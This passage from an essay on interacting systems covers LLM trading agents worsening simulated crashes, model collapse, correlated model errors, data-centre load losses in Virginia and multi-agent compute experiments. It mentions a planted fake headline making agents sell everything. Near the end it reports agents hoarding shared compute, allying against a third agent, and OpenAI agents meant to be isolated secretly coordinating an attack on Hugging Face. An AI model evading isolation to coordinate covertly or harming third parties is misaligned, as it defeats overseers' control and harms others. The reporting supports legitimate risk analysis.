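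Large numbers of similar trading agents may deepen a market crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models managed a holding in one stock, then simulated hundreds of agents that decided in the same way. When 400 of these agents tended to sell when prices fell, a simulated crash about the size of the 2010 flash crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each sale lowered the price that the other agents responded to, so the agents affected one another through the market.

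In a separate test, one fake headline made the agents sell everything and crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. The agents first failed together from a shared cause, and planting such a headline would be an attack. None of 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. Automatic halts and firm loss limits, both enforced outside the language model, removed the effect in both tests.

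People already use such agents with real money. Wang and Saxena noted that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. The Bank of England issued several warnings about them that year. In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was still working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to study whether AI agents herd (now Finance, 2026, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*). The study also covers safeguards such as an emergency switch that would limit or stop trading across a market.

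In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude or make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). All of these statements concerned possible events rather than an actual crash.

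### Training on another developer's output

AI systems affect each other more slowly through text than through prices, because one model's errors reach another developer's model only when that developer collects text containing them from the web and trains on it.

Repeated sampling from a bell curve shows how variety can disappear over generations. Each generation consists of 100 samples from a bell curve, and the next generation's curve takes its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from those samples alone. Samples tend to lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. A few runs in which the variance grew pull up this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

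In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in language models, which they called model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

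Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that old text stays on the web. When they added each model's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models no longer got steadily worse. The bell curve behaves the same way. Suppose each generation adds 100 samples to all the earlier ones and fits the next curve to the combined data. Generation k then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

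Both results can be right, because they assume different training data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) complicated the reassuring answer by finding that more data may stop improving a model if even a small fixed share of the total is synthetic. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in use and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. As of 2026, the dispute remains open over what real training sets contain, which most leading developers do not publish. Their models have kept improving as machine-written text has spread, which counts against a rapid collapse. Rare facts and styles could still become scarcer without much effect on average test scores.

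Coupling through training data has become a weaker example of Perrow's concept. Early on, a developer could easily overlook that its training data might include a competitor's output, but the danger is now well known. A gradual loss of variety is also closer to ordinary pollution, which Perrow did not count as an accident.

### When different models make the same mistake

Models can also share errors without having learned them from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

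Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Wang and Saxena cited a study of a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. It found that ten language-model forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation r, the effective number of independent forecasters is 10/(1 + 9r), so a result of 1.4 means that r is about 0.68.

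These errors are closer to common-mode failure than to an eco-system accident, because the likely causes are similar training text and similar methods. If one company switched off its model, the other company's model would still make the same mistake. In the 2007 sell-off, by contrast, the other funds would have avoided their losses if the first fund had not sold. Counting matching errors cannot always distinguish the two kinds of failure, because models that learned from each other's output would also make matching errors.

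A shared error can also lead to interactions once the models act on it. Wang and Saxena described an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models behaved more alike. In a real market, their trades would change the price for people and programs that had never seen the commentary.

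## AI systems that share computing and electricity

AI systems also depend on data centres and the power lines that supply them. A disturbance in a power line reaches neighbouring sites almost at once, far faster than errors spread through text. The best-documented cases come from Northern Virginia, where the utility Dominion Energy supplies two dense clusters of data centres. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, data centres there suddenly stopped drawing power that the grid could still supply. Each drop was about 1,500 MW or more, compared with the roughly 1,000 MW that a large nuclear reactor produces.

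### How a brief dip in voltage spreads

When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit on a power line, the voltage drops across the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. The dip might make the lights flicker in a house. It could stop the computers or cooling equipment in a data centre, so the owner installs backup power supplies that take over immediately.

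The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, described these supplies in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, its 2025 review of the first Virginia event. The usual kind runs the site from batteries and returns it to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Another kind uses a flywheel to keep the power flowing while a diesel engine starts, and staff normally have to switch the site back to the grid by hand. Some sites also count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to their own power until somebody reconnects them.

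One data centre disconnecting during a voltage dip hardly affects the grid, but when many disconnect together, power stations are suddenly producing much more electricity than customers use. The surplus speeds up the generators, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines and less voltage is lost along the way. Data centres guard against high voltage as well as low, so sites that stayed connected through the original dip may now disconnect, raising the voltage further.

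Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for so many customers to disconnect at once.

### Three events in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects against surges, failed on a 230,000-volt power line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to reconnect it. Utilities use this procedure because many faults clear on their own, but this one was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits. Within 82 seconds, the voltage in the area dropped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

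Data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power when their own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them from the grid. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to an interaction between the utility's reconnection attempts and the sites' dip counters. The dips came about 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first fault, so no one-minute period contained more than four. A counter set to trip at three dips in a minute would therefore have tripped, while one set to five would not.

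The grid operators had not expected the loss, but its effects were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which keep the voltage up when demand is heavy. A similar event on 17 February 2025 again removed about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, the company that runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

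The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230,000-volt line. Poorly tightened bolts had apparently made the sleeve overheat. As in 2024, the switches disconnected the line correctly and tried several times to reconnect it. Data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. According to PJM, the voltage then rose and caused a second group of sites using 1,099 MW to disconnect from the grid.

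The published totals differ because they measure different things. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's readings, and Dominion added its own:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,970 MW | First wave, by Dominion's count |
| 1,099 MW | Second wave, by Dominion's count |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two waves |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
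| 3,779 MW | Fall in demand across PJM's whole grid, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |

PJM's figure of about 3,800 MW is the last of these, rounded. The falls in demand are net changes, so they also reflect what other customers did in that minute and any data centres that returned to the grid before others left it. This may explain why the two waves add up to more than PJM's figure. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gave a total of roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the first wave alone.

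The recorded times are hard to reconcile. PJM's demand had already fallen by the full 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, but Dominion timed the second wave at 7:57:40. Two more attempts to reconnect the line came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so further dips may have helped disconnect the second group. Dominion also called its findings preliminary, so the second wave is good but not conclusive evidence that some data centres caused others to disconnect from the grid.

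Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand in about a minute. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM had nearly 4,000 MW more power than it needed. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on the grid's reliability. In November, when it asked for new rules, it described the same events as serious threats to reliability and safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the second concerns what could have happened.

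### Rules for staying connected

On 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the largest event, NERC sent grid companies a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind and only the third in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC wrote in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it issued the alert because large customers were leaving the grid, or making its power flows oscillate, within seconds. That left little or no time to respond, which is what Perrow meant by tight coupling.

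The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), listed seven "Essential Actions". Grid companies should find out how each data centre's backup equipment is set and study how much demand could disconnect from the grid at the same time. They should also test new sites with the computers running, install instruments that record faults, and arrange a way to contact the sites in an emergency. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not acting.

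Data centres received no orders because NERC's standards did not cover them, much as federal mine inspectors had no authority over the oil well at Lake Peigneur. On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to propose binding standards for them by the end of the year. It also wanted a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*). The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100,000 volts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They deal mainly with connection requirements and the data that planners need. PJM expected NERC's minimum requirements for "ride-through" (staying connected through a fault) to follow in 2027.

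In September 2026, PJM proposed that large data centres stay connected whenever the grid clears a fault normally. On 16 November, it sent FERC a formal proposal that would apply to sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM said the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had already been following them. By early December, both NERC and PJM had proposals before FERC, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

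Texas adopted ride-through requirements earlier, and they took effect on 1 August 2026. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, described the drawbacks of such rules in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an article in the trade magazine POWER. When a site stays connected, the disturbance reaches further into the building, and some existing equipment cannot stay connected safely. Savalia argued that data centres should still accept the rules and help to write them. In return, utilities should publish their reconnection sequences, because operators cannot adjust a site's counters to a sequence they have never seen.

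Wind and solar farms went through the same process. Their electronics were also set to disconnect during minor faults. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. Staying connected is only part of the solution, because data centres that do disconnect can disturb the grid again if they all reconnect at once.

### Were these eco-system accidents?

These events are weak examples of interactions among AI systems. The sites do much besides AI, and Dominion says that the two clusters process 70% of the world's internet traffic. NERC's alert covered AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centre work. The backup equipment reacted to the voltage, and it would have reacted the same way whatever the servers were running. AI matters mainly because it adds to demand. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to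 30,000 MW more by 2030.

The electrical events resemble Perrow's cases in other ways. Part of each loss was a common-mode failure, since many sites reacted separately to the same dip. But in 2024 most of the lasting loss came from an interaction between equipment that belonged to different owners. The utility's switches reconnected the line and the data centres counted dips, both as intended, and each site protected its own computers. Savalia thought that no individual setting was wrong, but that the owners had never coordinated them. If high voltage caused the second wave in 2026, the data centres also affected one another.

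The 2024 event comes closest to an eco-system accident because the grid operators did not expect it, although the general danger was not new. Owens, founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy, cited eight events between 2020 and 2023 in which faults near one industrial site in Texas cut demand by 400 to 700 MW. Irish data centres had also dropped off the grid twice in 2022, though by only 74 and 204 MW. The operators in Virginia could perhaps have learned from these cases, but they would still have needed to know how nearby sites counted voltage dips.

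By July 2026, ignorance was a much weaker excuse. NERC had explained the link publicly in January 2025, a second event had followed within weeks, and the alert had been out since May. The repeat was therefore more like the later Denver tremors, which continued after people had begun to blame the army's well. It was mostly an ordinary engineering failure, since coordinating protective equipment is a basic part of electrical engineering. However, PJM could not tell from the general link alone which sites would disconnect or how much demand would be lost, and planners often lacked the settings they needed to work that out.

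The three events did too little damage to be good examples of accidents in Perrow's sense, and were closer to near misses. They do show that backup systems that work well individually can strain the grid they share, and that this can happen again after experts have described the problem in detail.

### Agents that share a server

Agents can also compete for computing power itself. In one of the experiments in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, or 20 trillion calculations a second. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops, and more computing let it do better work. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it had asked for. If they came to more, the server cut them all:

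amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)²

Suppose the other four agents each ask for 4. An agent that also asks for 4 receives 4. If it asks for 8, the total requested rises to 24, so it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each. An agent receives the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do. But if all five ask for 8, each receives only 2, half of what each would receive if all five asked for 4.

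The researchers gave the agents two goals, to do good work and to avoid triggering the cut, and varied which came first. Agents that put their own work first wasted the most capacity. Agents that put avoiding the cut first and agents with no stated order did better. No version avoided the cuts entirely, even though the agents received a report each round on how much computing had been allocated and how large the cut was. Some kept their requests high and left it to others to ask for less.

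The size of the loss depends on the squared term in the formula. If the server had cut requests in simple proportion, it would have delivered its full 20 teraflops however much the agents requested. The experiment was also small, with three repetitions of each version. It is more useful for showing that telling agents about a shared limit did not keep them within it. Huang and colleagues suggested firm limits or better coordination instead of relying on instructions.

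This was not an eco-system accident, because the agents knew about the limit and could see the effect of exceeding it. Economists would call it an externality. The Virginia data centres had a similar incentive by 2026. Switching to batteries costs a site almost nothing, as Savalia noted, while losing its computers is very expensive, and the grid bears much of the strain. These incentives are a reason to expect binding rules to work better than warnings in both cases. An eco-system accident on a shared server would require owners who did not realise that their agents were slowing one another down, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

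In a second experiment, agents formed alliances. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed the same processor for a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job. Together they needed 30 hours, but only 20 were available at a low price. An agent that finished a job could move one of the others to the front of the queue. A did this after its first job in four of six trials, and it moved C up each time. In some of these trials, it described C as an ally.

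When promotions were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours. B's first job then cost $900, but B had started with only $180. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance was shorter. A still finished both jobs, but C finished only the first, and fewer trials ended with a monopoly of the cheap hours. The rules openly allowed one agent to help another, so B was harmed by a choice rather than an unseen link.

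A much larger case of coordination occurred outside such experiments in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated and acted together in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had assumed the agents were separate, and as in Perrow's cases, that assumption proved wrong. But this was not an eco-system accident, because the agents coordinated deliberately.
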